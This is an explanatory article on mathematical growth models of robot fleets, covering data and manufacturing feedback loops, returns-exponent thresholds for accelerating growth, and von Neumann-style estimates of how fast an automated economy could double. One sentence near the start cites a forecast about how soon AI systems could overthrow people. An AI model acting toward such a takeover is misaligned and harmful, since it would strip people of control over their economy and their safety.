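# Growth models of robot fleets: manufacturing, deployment, data and capability

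## Fleet, production, data and capability as one loop

Growth models of robot fleets describe mathematically how the number of working robots changes when existing robots help add new ones. Working robots record data, engineers use it to train better software, and the improved robots attract more buyers. Robots can also work in the factories that make robots. Most of the mathematics comes from economics and the study of populations, and it is used here mainly to determine whether growth speeds up, keeps a steady percentage rate or fades.

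The answer matters for forecasts of how fast AI could change the physical world, because software alone cannot build a power station. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe a future in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this to start later and run slower than the rise in AI's cognitive abilities. They also think its speed would affect how big an economic and military lead one country could gain, and how soon AI systems could overthrow people. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, lists as an open question whether a bigger market share brings data that leads to progress. Many forecasters skip that question. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes most stories of an AI takeoff for assuming fast robotics progress without specifying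 which problems someone has to solve, whereas forecasters who use a growth model at least have to state their assumptions.

### The loop in one company

Figure, a Californian company, makes humanoid robots and the AI model, Helix, that controls them. All four quantities appear in its business.

*Production* is the number of new robots per day or per year. In *Ramping Figure 03 Production* (April 2026), Figure reported that its factory had gone from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days and had delivered over 350 robots. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November, at a cost 90% below that of the previous model. That is about 650 more robots in a little over six months, or three or four a day, so the line could reach one an hour but averaged far less.

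The *fleet* (R) is the number of robots at work at a given time, which can be much smaller than the number built or announced. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" already working for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited task. As a source of data, the fleet includes only robots whose experience reaches a shared training set.

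*Effective data* (D) is accumulated training data after a discount for repetition. A thousand hours of handling the same box on the same belt add much less than a thousand hours spread across a thousand kitchens. A larger fleet surely gives Figure more data for Helix, as the company says, but people also supply a great deal of it. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which the company pays people to upload videos of human work. By November, Koetsier reports, the Index platform was taking in 81 minutes of training data every second, equivalent to 4,860 cameras running continuously. A thousand robots, each filming day and night, would supply about a fifth as much.

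*Capability* (A) is useful output per robot, which is easily confused with the success rate on a test. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's human-behaviour dataset. Useful output probably did not rise sixfold as the success rate did, because a household that has to check every bed and remake nearly half of them has saved little work.

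A larger fleet gathers more data, which makes the robots more capable. More capable robots attract more buyers, whose orders raise production and so enlarge the fleet. When robots build robots, a larger fleet also raises production directly.

At Figure, data clearly improves capability, but the link from fleet to data is weak. The main demonstration in the April announcement was a robot that climbs stairs by sight, a skill it learned in simulation on thousands of random terrains. The company also buys much of its data. It had paid its uploaders $15 million by the time it introduced Index, and it committed over $1 billion to data and compute for the following twelve months.

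### Two loops under one name

Talk of a robotics "flywheel" often runs two loops together.

In the *data loop*, deployment improves the model. Chef Robotics' *Building a General-Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation (Part 3)* (2026) describes one cycle. The company trained a model on human demonstrations, ran it on a robot that assembles burgers, added only the successful runs to the training set and retrained. The success rate rose from 75% to 91.3% with 4.5% more data. These are the company's own figures for one task. The amount of added data probably doesn't explain so large a gain by itself. A likelier reason is that the new runs matched the conditions the robot works in.

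Chris Paxton, in It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, doubts that the loop generally works this well. Paxton argues that most useful work requires a success rate of 97% to 99.9% or more. The easiest way to reach that rate is to narrow the task, but a robot doing a narrow task rarely encounters anything new. Paxton makes exceptions for driving and homes. Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the robotics company Nomagic, is much more enthusiastic about deployment data in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* and compares it to the internet text that made language models possible, but also says that companies mostly discard it.

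In the *manufacturing loop*, robots make more robots. A fleet could keep growing this way without any learning or gain in capability. Figure promised in *BotQ*, its March 2025 factory announcement, that humanoids would assemble components and carry materials there within the year. In April 2026, Figure attributed its faster output to custom software, supplier checks and inspection, and did not mention humanoids on the line.

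FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is a better example. It describes using robots to load its machining cells and to cast, unload and deburr its motor parts. But the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) at one point put FANUC's output at about 8,000 robots a month, with capacity for 11,000. Since about a quarter of its capacity was idle, FANUC's output was probably limited by orders rather than by the number of robots available to build more.

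Under *demand-led* production, the wider economy supplies as many robots as buyers want, and people and ordinary machinery do most of the work of building them. Under *self-reproducing* production, robots do most of that work, so the size of the fleet limits how fast it can grow. Better robots speed up demand-led growth by attracting more buyers, and self-reproducing growth by building robots faster, even if no outside customer wants one.

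### Stocks, flows and exponents

A stock is an amount at a moment, and a flow is an amount per unit of time. The fleet is a stock. Production is the flow into it, and worn-out robots are the flow out. Stored data is also a stock, and newly recorded experience is the flow into it. If 1,000 robots each record 5,000 hours of new experience a year, and the company starts with 5 million hours stored, the stored data doubles in one year. The next doubling takes two years, and the one after that takes four. A fleet of fixed size keeps adding data, but the percentage growth of the data keeps falling. Only a growing fleet can sustain that percentage.

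The models usually describe each arrow with a power law, *y = c·xᵖ*, where *c* is a constant and *p* is the exponent. Doubling *x* multiplies *y* by 2ᵖ, which is 4 if *p* is 2, 2 if *p* is 1, 1.41 if *p* is 0.5, and 1.07 if *p* is 0.1. For small changes, *p* is roughly the percentage change in *y* divided by the percentage change in *x*.

| Arrow | Exponent | What one percent more of the first gives |
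|---|---|---|
| Fleet → data | Fleet-data exponent, φ | φ percent more effective data per year |
| Data → capability | Data returns exponent, η | η percent more useful output per robot |
| Capability → demand | Demand exponent, ε | ε percent more robots that buyers want |
| Fleet → production | Production exponent, α | α percent more robot output, with capability fixed |

The exponents multiply along a chain. If η is 0.5 and ε is 2, both invented values, 10% more data gives about 5% more capability, and buyers then want a fleet about 10% larger. How the exponents combine determines whether the whole loop speeds up or fades.

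### Patterns of growth

Five invented fleets, each starting with 100 robots, show the patterns that matter.

| Pattern | Rule | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Output stays at 40 a year | 100 | 140 | 180 | 220 | 260 | 300 | 500 |
| Polynomial | Output starts at 44 and rises by 8 each year | 100 | 144 | 196 | 256 | 324 | 400 | 900 |
| Exponential | Fleet grows 30% a year | 100 | 130 | 169 | 220 | 286 | 371 | 1,379 |
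| Super-exponential | Growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%... | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 360 | 6,704 |
| Finite-time blow-up | Growth rate rises in proportion to the fleet | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 | infinite at year 6 |

The linear and exponential fleets both stand at 220 in year three. Someone with a few noisy annual counts could not tell them apart, and could easily mistake the super-exponential fleet for the laggard. The percentage growth in each year separates them better:

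| Pattern | Year 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 29% | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| Polynomial | 44% | 36% | 31% | 27% | 23% |
| Exponential | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Super-exponential | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Finite-time blow-up | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

The growth models also differ in *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. At 30% growth a year, it stays at about 2.6 years. In linear and polynomial growth, it lengthens. In the last row, the first doubling takes three years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time approaches six years as the number of doublings grows without limit, so the formula reaches infinity in year six.

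No real fleet can do that. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such a singularity as a sign of where a model must break down. In a famous example, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve matched the estimates to within about 7% and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, the date in the paper's full title. That date has now passed, and the extrapolation failed despite the good fit over nearly two thousand years. Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* re-examines the pattern with data up to 2023 and describes its end.

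Growth can also accelerate without blowing up, that is, without reaching infinity at a finite date, as in the fourth row. Ord gives a similar example, with monthly growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, and shows that it never blows up. Growth blows up only if the *generation time*, Ord's term for the time one full turn of the feedback loop takes, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Factories take time to build and robots take time to gather experience, so the fourth row is a much more plausible model of robot growth than the fifth.

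### A limit on the level or on the rate

A robot fleet's growth can be limited in two ways. A limit on the fleet's size, perhaps set by the work or energy available to the robots, eventually stops growth and flattens the curve into an S. If the limit is on the growth rate instead, the fleet keeps growing but stops accelerating. For example, if building a robot factory always takes some minimum time, the fleet may settle into exponential growth at a high rate for a long time.

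If the super-exponential fleet's growth rate is capped at 50% a year, the fleet has about 2,740 robots in year ten instead of 6,704 and is still growing by half every year, whereas a ceiling of 1,000 robots would have stopped its growth by then.

The choice of measure also affects whether capability appears to have a limit. A test success rate cannot exceed 100%. Ord points out that as it approaches 100%, the mean time between failures, computed from the same performance, goes to infinity without anything unusual happening in the world. Capability, measured as useful output per robot, can keep rising even after a robot stops failing, because the robot can still get faster.

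### Robots do not design their successors

Selvaraj and Kuosmanen, who founded the start-up Safe Robotics, doubt that robotics has a real feedback loop. In SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, they start from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that a field moves fastest when its products help to make the next generation. Better chips run better chip-design software, and AI that writes code helps to build the next AI. They put robots in the same class as airliners, which don't help to design the next airliner. A robot moves objects around, and they write of the robot and its model that "neither one designs nor trains its successor". They allow one small exception for the data a fleet collects, but say robots can gather it only at the speed of physical work.

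On design they are right, at least so far. Figure's engineers made the Figure 03 cheaper to build by redesigning it: parts that had spent over a week on a cutting machine now take under 20 seconds in a mould, as Figure explained. No robot came up with that. The exception for data may be less small than they suggest, though. They expect the next gains in robot models to come from reinforcement learning, that is, from trial and error, and they say this needs a fleet generating experience in the real world. (They are also building such a fleet for other developers to use.)

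The stronger reply is that growth in the number of robots needs labour, which robots can supply, but no design work from them. Forethought has in mind an array of machines, spread over many factories, that make parts for one another and can together reproduce the array, rather than a single humanoid that builds a copy of itself. Such a system grows exponentially even with fixed technology, and Forethought's rough guess is that the first doublings would take from about a year to a few years. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles, and human engineers or AI software could find that improvement just as well as a robot could.

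All this assumes that the machines can do all the work of making robots. FANUC's robots already cast parts for robot motors, but people still decide how many robots to order. A fleet that could do nine-tenths of the work would still have to wait for people to do the rest.

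## Returns exponents and the conditions for accelerating growth

Whether a robot fleet's percentage growth rate keeps rising depends on a simple combination of returns exponents. Three equations are enough to find this combination. They form a model simplified for exposition, with one kind of robot, one kind of data and no delays.

### Robots that build robots

- Data: dD/dt = R^φ
- Capability: A = D^η
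- Fleet: dR/dt = s·A·R^α − δ·R

The term dD/dt is the amount by which effective data D grow per year, and dR/dt is the equivalent for the fleet R. The constant s sets how quickly robots build more robots, and δ is the share of the fleet that wears out each year. Choosing suitable units removes the other constants.

Leave wear aside for the moment. Dividing the fleet equation by the data equation removes time and leaves the number of robots added per unit of new data:

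dR/dD = s·D^η·R^(α−φ)

Moving the R terms to the left and integrating both sides shows that, once the fleet has far outgrown its starting size, R rises in proportion to D^((1+η)/(1+φ−α)). With this in place of R, the data equation becomes

dD/dt = constant × D^m, where m = φ(1+η)/(1+φ−α)

A quantity that follows such an equation blows up if m is above 1, grows exponentially if m is exactly 1, and grows polynomially if m is below 1. A little rearranging shows that m is above 1 exactly when

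α + φη > 1

(If α is 1 + φ or more, the integral takes a different form, but manufacturing then blows up even without data.) Below the threshold, the fleet grows as a power of time. With α = 0.5, φ = 1 and η = 0.2, the sum is 0.7 and the fleet eventually grows as the fourth power of time.

A fleet that is one percent larger builds α percent more robots straight away. It also gathers φ percent more data, which in time makes each robot φη percent more productive, including at building robots. If the two effects add up to more than one percent, production grows faster than the fleet, so the fleet's percentage growth rate rises.

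When α = 1, any positive η is enough to make growth accelerate. This is mostly because of α, since a fleet with α = 1 grows exponentially even without learning, and the slightest improvement in the robots then makes growth faster than exponential. In their review of the macroeconomics of AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that self-replicating machines would dramatically raise the growth rate even if they did no research.

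α is 1 if nothing else is in short supply and doubling the number of robots doubles the number they build. If robots account for 90% of the input to production and the other 10% is fixed, a standard production function gives α = 0.9, and φη then has to exceed 0.1 for growth to accelerate. Even 0.9 is optimistic, because it assumes that extra robots can partly make up for missing people or materials. If they can't, α falls towards zero as the missing input becomes the limit on production.

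The fleet-data exponent φ is probably below 1 as well, since robots doing similar work record similar data. *Physical AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, which would correspond to φ of about 0.63.

### Robots that buyers order

For demand-led production, suppose that buyers want a fleet of R = A^ε, again in suitable units, and that manufacturers supply it at once. Since A = D^η, the fleet is D^(εη), and the data equation becomes

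dD/dt = D^(φεη)

The fleet now blows up only if

φεη > 1

Because this loop has no α term, its growth accelerates only if data improve the robots, and better robots attract buyers, strongly enough that the loop's output exceeds its input.

The same data exponent can therefore produce either accelerating or slowing growth. Suppose η = 0.2 and φ = 1. If robots build robots with α = 1, the sum is 1.2 and the fleet blows up. If buyers order the robots and ε is 2, the product is 0.4 and the fleet grows roughly as the two-thirds power of time, which is slower than linear.

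Growth accelerates if α (for robots that build robots) or ε (for robots that buyers order) is above the value in this table:

| η | α, if φ = 1 | α, if φ = 0.63 | ε, if φ = 1 | ε, if φ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 3.2 |

An ε of 10 means that robots 10% more useful would have about 2.6 times as many buyers. That might happen for a while if a small improvement makes robots cheaper than human workers across a whole industry, but it seems unlikely to last. The columns for ε are surely the relevant ones for a company like FANUC, which has a quarter of its capacity idle.

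A company that keeps a fixed number of robots running gathers data at a steady rate, so capability rises as the η-th power of time. With η = 0.2, doubling capability takes 32 times as much data. A company that starts with one year's worth of data would wait 31 years for the first doubling and another 992 for the second.

If the fleet instead grows at a rate set by outside factors, such as a government buying robots on a fixed schedule, capability also grows exponentially, but more slowly. Its doubling time is the fleet's doubling time divided by φη. If the fleet grows 30% a year and φη = 0.2, capability doubles in about 13 years. A forecaster who sees fleet, data and capability all growing exponentially could mistake this for a feedback loop, even though the robots' performance had no effect on the fleet's size.

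### How soon the formula reaches infinity

For α = φ = 1 and no wear, the equations also give a date. Once early transients have faded, R is s·D^(1+η)/(1+η). The fleet's growth rate g is s·D^η. Adding up the time that each further unit of data takes, all the way to infinity, gives

T = (1+η)/(η·g)

where T is the time left until the blow-up and g is the fleet's growth rate when the clock starts. A fleet that is doubling once a year has g = 0.69. Its growth rate is twice as high when half of T has passed, and by then the fleet is already much larger:

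| η | T, in years | Years until the growth rate doubles | Growth of the fleet by then | The same period at a constant one-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 7.9 | 2,048-fold | 245-fold |
| 0.2 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 64-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 8-fold | 4.5-fold |

In the top row (η = 0.1), a fleet of 1,000 robots would pass two million before its growth rate had doubled. A larger fleet would probably run out of customers, materials or electricity first. When returns to data are weak, a fleet may therefore grow almost exponentially for nearly all its realistic life, even though the equations eventually blow up.

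Early transients matter for companies that buy data. On the path that the formula describes, with η = 0.2 and a one-year doubling time, the data stock equals about 1.7 years of the current fleet's work. Suppose a company has bought a hundred times that much data, and its fleet also starts out doubling every year. For years, the robots' own recordings add almost nothing to the stock, so the fleet grows at a nearly constant rate until it is large enough to be a significant source of data. The blow-up then comes after about 15 years instead of 8.7. Figure, which gets most of its data from people filming themselves, is in roughly this position.

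*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) derives a more general formula for the date. If a quantity A follows dA/dt = k·A^n with n > 1, the time left until A becomes infinite is 1/[(n − 1) × current growth rate]. For the robot fleet, n = 1 + η/(1+η), which gives the same T.

Kendiukhov's own example, about AI that designs AI, shows how sensitive such dates are to assumptions. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence is 100 times ahead. On these assumptions, AI catches up in ten years and its performance becomes infinite 2.2 years later, which puts the singularity around 2030. Kendiukhov regards this date as a lower bound.

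Random shocks make the date even less certain. In Kendiukhov's simulations, growth that exploded after 25 periods without shocks took about 26, 85 or 180 periods with them, and in some runs it did not explode within 200. Strong enough shocks also made this kind of growth look exponential. A few years of steady percentage growth in robot numbers would therefore be poor evidence against a feedback loop, particularly one with a small η.

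### Wear and the smallest viable fleet

When the model includes wear again, a fleet can die out. If α = φ = 1, as before, a fleet that starts with no data has zero capability, so it initially builds nothing and shrinks while it learns. It survives if it learns enough before too many robots wear out.

Dividing the equations as before gives dR/dD = s·D^η − δ, and integrating from a starting fleet R₀ gives

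R = R₀ + s·D^(1+η)/(1+η) − δ·D

The fleet is smallest when s·D^η = δ, which is when robots build replacements exactly as fast as they wear out. This happens at D = (δ/s)^(1/η), the break-even stock of data. Putting that value into the equation for R and requiring that some robots remain gives the smallest starting fleet that avoids dying out:

R₀ > (η/(1+η))·δ·(δ/s)^(1/η)

Suppose that robots break even after a million robot-years of data, that a fifth of them wear out each year, and that η is 0.2. The fleet then needs to start with about 33,000 robots. If the company has bought half of the break-even data in advance, 5,900 robots are enough. If it has bought all of the data, there is no minimum. Paying people for video may be a cheap way to get through the period when robots earn too little to cover the cost of replacing them.

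The exponent 1/η makes the critical fleet size very sensitive to the rate at which robots build robots. Halving s makes the smallest viable fleet 4 times as large if η is 0.5, 32 times as large if η is 0.2, and 1,024 times as large if η is 0.1. A low η therefore delays the acceleration and can put the fleet size needed to start it out of reach, even though any positive η is enough in theory.

A fleet is in no danger of dying out if α is below 1, because a small fleet then has plenty of the other inputs for each robot. But wear makes a sub-threshold fleet grow much more slowly. In the earlier example with α = 0.5 and η = 0.2, wear reduces growth from the fourth power of time to the two-thirds power, the same as for the demand-led fleet with ε = 2.

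When production only just outpaces wear, the fleet settles near the size at which s·A·R^α = δ·R, and that size is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The factory then behaves like a buyer with a demand exponent ε = 1/(1−α), which is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9. As α approaches 1, ε goes to infinity, so a fleet that can do everything needed to reproduce itself is equivalent to a buyer with unlimited demand for robots. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about the data loop could come from this difference in demand exponent and have little to do with data.

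### Capability ceilings and data that go out of date

Power laws have no upper limit, but a real robot can lift a box only so fast. Suppose that capability stops rising at some level A_max. With α = 1 the fleet equation becomes

dR/dt = (s·A_max − δ)·R

and this is plain exponential growth. Take the fleet with η = 0.2 that is doubling once a year, ignore wear, and let the ceiling be twice its present capability. The fleet reaches the ceiling after 4.3 years, having grown 64-fold, and from then on doubles every six months. Someone who cares about the number of robots in ten years would hardly be reassured to hear that the model has no singularity.

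A ceiling restricts growth far more under the other assumptions. If α is below 1, growth becomes polynomial, and wear eventually stops it. If buyers order the robots, the fleet stops growing at A_max^ε as soon as the ceiling is reached.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect them in AI research because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others, and the parts it speeds up may be close to their limits. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, a robot that succeeds in half of its attempts can at most double its output by failing less often.

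Data can lose their value too. Recordings from an old gripper may be of little use for a new one, and a warehouse changes its layout. If a share ω of the data goes out of date each year, the data equation becomes

dD/dt = R^φ − ω·D

Below the threshold, the fleet now levels off. New data only just replace what is lost, new robots only just replace those that wear out, and solving the two conditions together gives a final size of

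R = (s/(δ·ω^η))^(1/(1−α−φη))

With α = 0.5, φ = 1 and η = 0.2, halving the rate at which data go out of date makes the final fleet 59% larger, while halving the rate at which robots wear out makes it ten times as large. Both effects are bigger the closer the fleet is to the threshold.

Above the threshold, a growing fleet can collect data faster than its old data depreciate, because most of its data are always recent. Depreciation raises the size of the smallest viable fleet but doesn't prevent the blow-up. It may matter more in a full economic model. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives a finite-time explosion from data and capital, but the result rests partly on the assumption that data never depreciate.

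### How the published conditions compare

Economists who study AI research have found the same kind of threshold in much more general models. Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a network of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, which, like the exponents above, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. If the total is above 1, growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs.

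When several stocks build up at once, as robots and data do, they use a condition from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* It starts from a table of how strongly each stock affects the growth of every other. For the robot model the table is short:

| | One percent more robots | One percent more data |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to the fleet, in percent | α | η |
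| Yearly addition to the data, in percent | φ | 0 |

Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies growth, is above 1. This eigenvalue is (α + √(α² + 4φη))/2, which is above 1 exactly when α + φη is. With α = 0.9 and φη = 0.2 it is 1.08, although neither manufacturing nor learning would pass the threshold alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about rival AI developers, whose advances can reinforce one another enough to sustain acceleration even if no single developer's own feedback loop does. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research produces a singularity within six years when combined with only 5% automation in other sectors.

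In the general framework of Cunningham and colleagues, higher output pays for computing power as well as data, and the two effects on capability add up. The robot model leaves out this spending on computing power. If a robot company spends its growing revenue on both computing power and data, the demand-led condition becomes easier to meet. With η = 0.2, φ = 1 and ε = 3, data alone give a product of 0.6. If computing power grew in step with the fleet and also had an exponent of 0.2, the total would be 1.2.

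They have also tried to measure how close AI research is to meeting their condition, which is met if a one-point rise on a common index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and that figure has been rising. For robots, the most useful similar measurement would be how production responds to a larger fleet, because whether growth accelerates depends so heavily on α.

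*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) ties the threshold to physical and financial resources. The paper starts with a measure of how strongly AI capability speeds up its own improvement, then adds one term each for computing power, data and energy. Each term combines the input's exponent with the percentage by which the input grows when capability grows by one percent. Blow-up is possible if the sum exceeds 1 and no physical limit binds.

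To apply this framework to robots, one can substitute fleet size for capability. On the accelerating path with α = φ = 1 and η = 0.2, one percent more robots comes with 0.83 percent more data, so the sum is 1 + 0.2 × 0.83, or about 1.17. This agrees with the simple threshold. But the 0.83 is a result of the model. An estimate from past data holds only while the fleet keeps growing in the same way, and it could be badly wrong for a company that has so far bought most of its data.

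The supply limits are more useful for robotics. Jafari and colleagues show that capital grows at most exponentially if companies must pay to borrow, can borrow only in proportion to what they own, and earn diminishing profits on extra capital. They also show that inputs grow less than proportionally with capital when suppliers charge more for larger orders or rapid expansion is expensive. For example, if capital grows 60% a year and usable data only 30%, one percent more capital comes with little more than half a percent more data. In robotics, a shortage of motors or bearings that pushes up prices would have the same effect and pull α below 1.

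Limited electric power does not always prevent a blow-up. In the theorem, it rules one out only if the improvement from each unit of power rises no more than proportionally with capability. If the improvement rises faster, the equations can still reach infinity on a fixed supply. A power limit is more likely to prevent a blow-up for robots, because moving a kilogram of steel takes some minimum energy however clever the robot is.

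The framework has a few errors. One of its two bounds on the date of a blow-up is negative. It also includes a case in which capital reaches infinity at a finite date and capability supposedly does not, although the paper's inequality implies that capability does too, by the same date. This probably doesn't matter much in practice, since the paper's limits on borrowing keep capital from reaching infinity.

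All these thresholds assume power laws, at least locally. Ord and Kendiukhov both give a test that works for any growth rule dA/dt = f(A). The integral of 1/f(A) adds up the time needed for each small increase in A, and if the integral up to infinity is finite, A reaches infinity in finite time. Ord uses the test to show that assuming a power law makes such a singularity look more likely than it should. Under a power law, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but under the rule dA/dt = A·log(A), growth is faster than any exponential and A still remains finite at every finite time.

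The robot model behaves this way if capability rises with the logarithm of data instead of a power of data, with α = φ = 1 as before. Dividing the equations as before shows that data then grow at a rate proportional to D·log(D), so the fleet accelerates forever but never blows up. Robot experiments may not be able to distinguish the logarithm from a power law, because ordinary scatter in test results could hide the difference. As data grow a hundredfold, D^0.1 rises from 1 to 1.58, while 1 + 0.1·ln(D) rises from 1 to 1.46. The difference becomes large only much later. The fleet's growth rate doubles after a 1,024-fold increase in data under the power law, and after a 22,000-fold increase under the logarithm.

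## How fast robots and factories could reproduce themselves

The *reproduction rate* of an automated economy is the fastest rate at which it can grow if it uses all its output to make more of itself and its technology stays the same. In the fleet equation of the preceding section, it is the growth rate net of wear when capability is fixed and machines supply every input (α = 1).

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

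The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate for an economy whose industries supply one another. Two industries are enough to show the idea. Suppose that each factory makes 100 robots a year and that 400 robots can build one factory a year. Nothing wears out, and everything else is free. Growth then depends on how many robots there are per factory:

| Robots per factory | Yearly growth rate of robots | Yearly growth rate of factories |
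|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 25% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 100% |

With 200 robots per factory, robots and factories both grow at 50% a year, so the ratio stays constant. At any other ratio, one grows more slowly than 50%. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate that all the necessary goods can sustain together. Here it is 0.5 a year, a doubling time of 1.4 years. If a factory makes *a* robots a year and a robot builds *b* factories a year, the rate is √(ab).

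Because of the square root, doubling each factory's robot output raises the growth rate only from 0.5 to 0.71. If an economy starts with ten robots per factory, its robots initially grow at 1,000% a year and its factories at 2.5%, so counting only the robots would badly overestimate how fast the economy can keep growing.

With hundreds of industries, the same condition becomes a matrix equation:

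x = M·x + W·x + g·K·x

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. M gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, W the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and K the stock of buildings and machines it needs. The output left after supplying these materials, services and replacements goes into new equipment. The equation balances with positive outputs at only one growth rate, g, and the economy grows fastest with that mix of outputs.

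### An estimate from US industry

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies von Neumann's method to the US government's 2017 data on what 402 industries buy from one another. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The author, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that such an AI could also operate robots, so people would no longer be the scarce input. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year with no new technology, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

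Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses the 398 industries for which the tables match up and adds the complications one at a time. "Emergency" use means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, except during maintenance.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate, emergency use | Doubling time, emergency use | Doubling time, present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
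| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |

For comparison, US manufacturing grew by about 5% in total between 2022 and 2025, after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026). Binder attributes the gap mainly to reinvestment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be useless today because nobody would be available to staff them.

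The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. The article has a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvests half of its output doubles every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out the construction delays, since it implies that an economy that reinvests all of its output would double every ten months. Halving the table's annual growth rate of 0.59 would give a doubling time of about 28 months.

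In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%, but robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4%. Robots are thus a small part of what a robot economy has to reproduce, and even if robots and computing were free, the growth rate would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85.

More expensive robots and computing would matter much more than the article suggests. It calls the effect of a tenfold increase in their cost insignificant, but in the technical series such an increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. The cost of computing is the greater concern because the central estimate assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. That assumption relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

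A reader of the first part of the series suspected that advanced chips would slow everything down, because chip production is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital to do so, but conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the broader sectors. That worry seems fair, because an input-output table measures industries in dollars, so a small industry that takes many years to expand looks much like one that could double in months.

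Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since people do not want twice as many cars every year. Binder argues in the article that a country or company that consumed its output would fall behind a competitor that reinvested it. He adds that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Such growth depends on somebody wanting industrial capacity for its own sake.

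The estimate does not depend much on American data. For 16 industrial countries with usable figures, Binder finds doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years, with Germany the slowest. The choice of production methods has a larger effect. According to the third part of the series, the reproduction rate of US industry has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers replaced workers with machines, and each dollar of output now requires more capital. An economy with cheap robot labour could return to some of the older methods, do without offices, and build equipment that lasts only a few years. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months, but he regards several of the changes as uncertain.

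### Getting there from the present economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of capital. The United States has plenty of shops and houses but too few machine tools, so the second part of the series calculates the fastest way to move from the current mix to the right one while people's consumption stays at its present level.

In the simple version Binder starts with, investors put a fixed amount into an automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests all its own output at the von Neumann rate. If the investment is 13% of GDP, roughly what the US now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is only 0.1% of GDP, doubling takes about twelve years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years because compounding soon makes up for the smaller investment.

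The full version follows 71 sectors. Binder uses the output of utilities as a measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. The times below leave out construction delays:

| Utilities output | Years at present use | Years at emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the present level | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

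With half of output saved, an average construction delay of half a year and emergency use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy starts with so little of them. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the early years, since investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. More people might also work in factories during those years than before.

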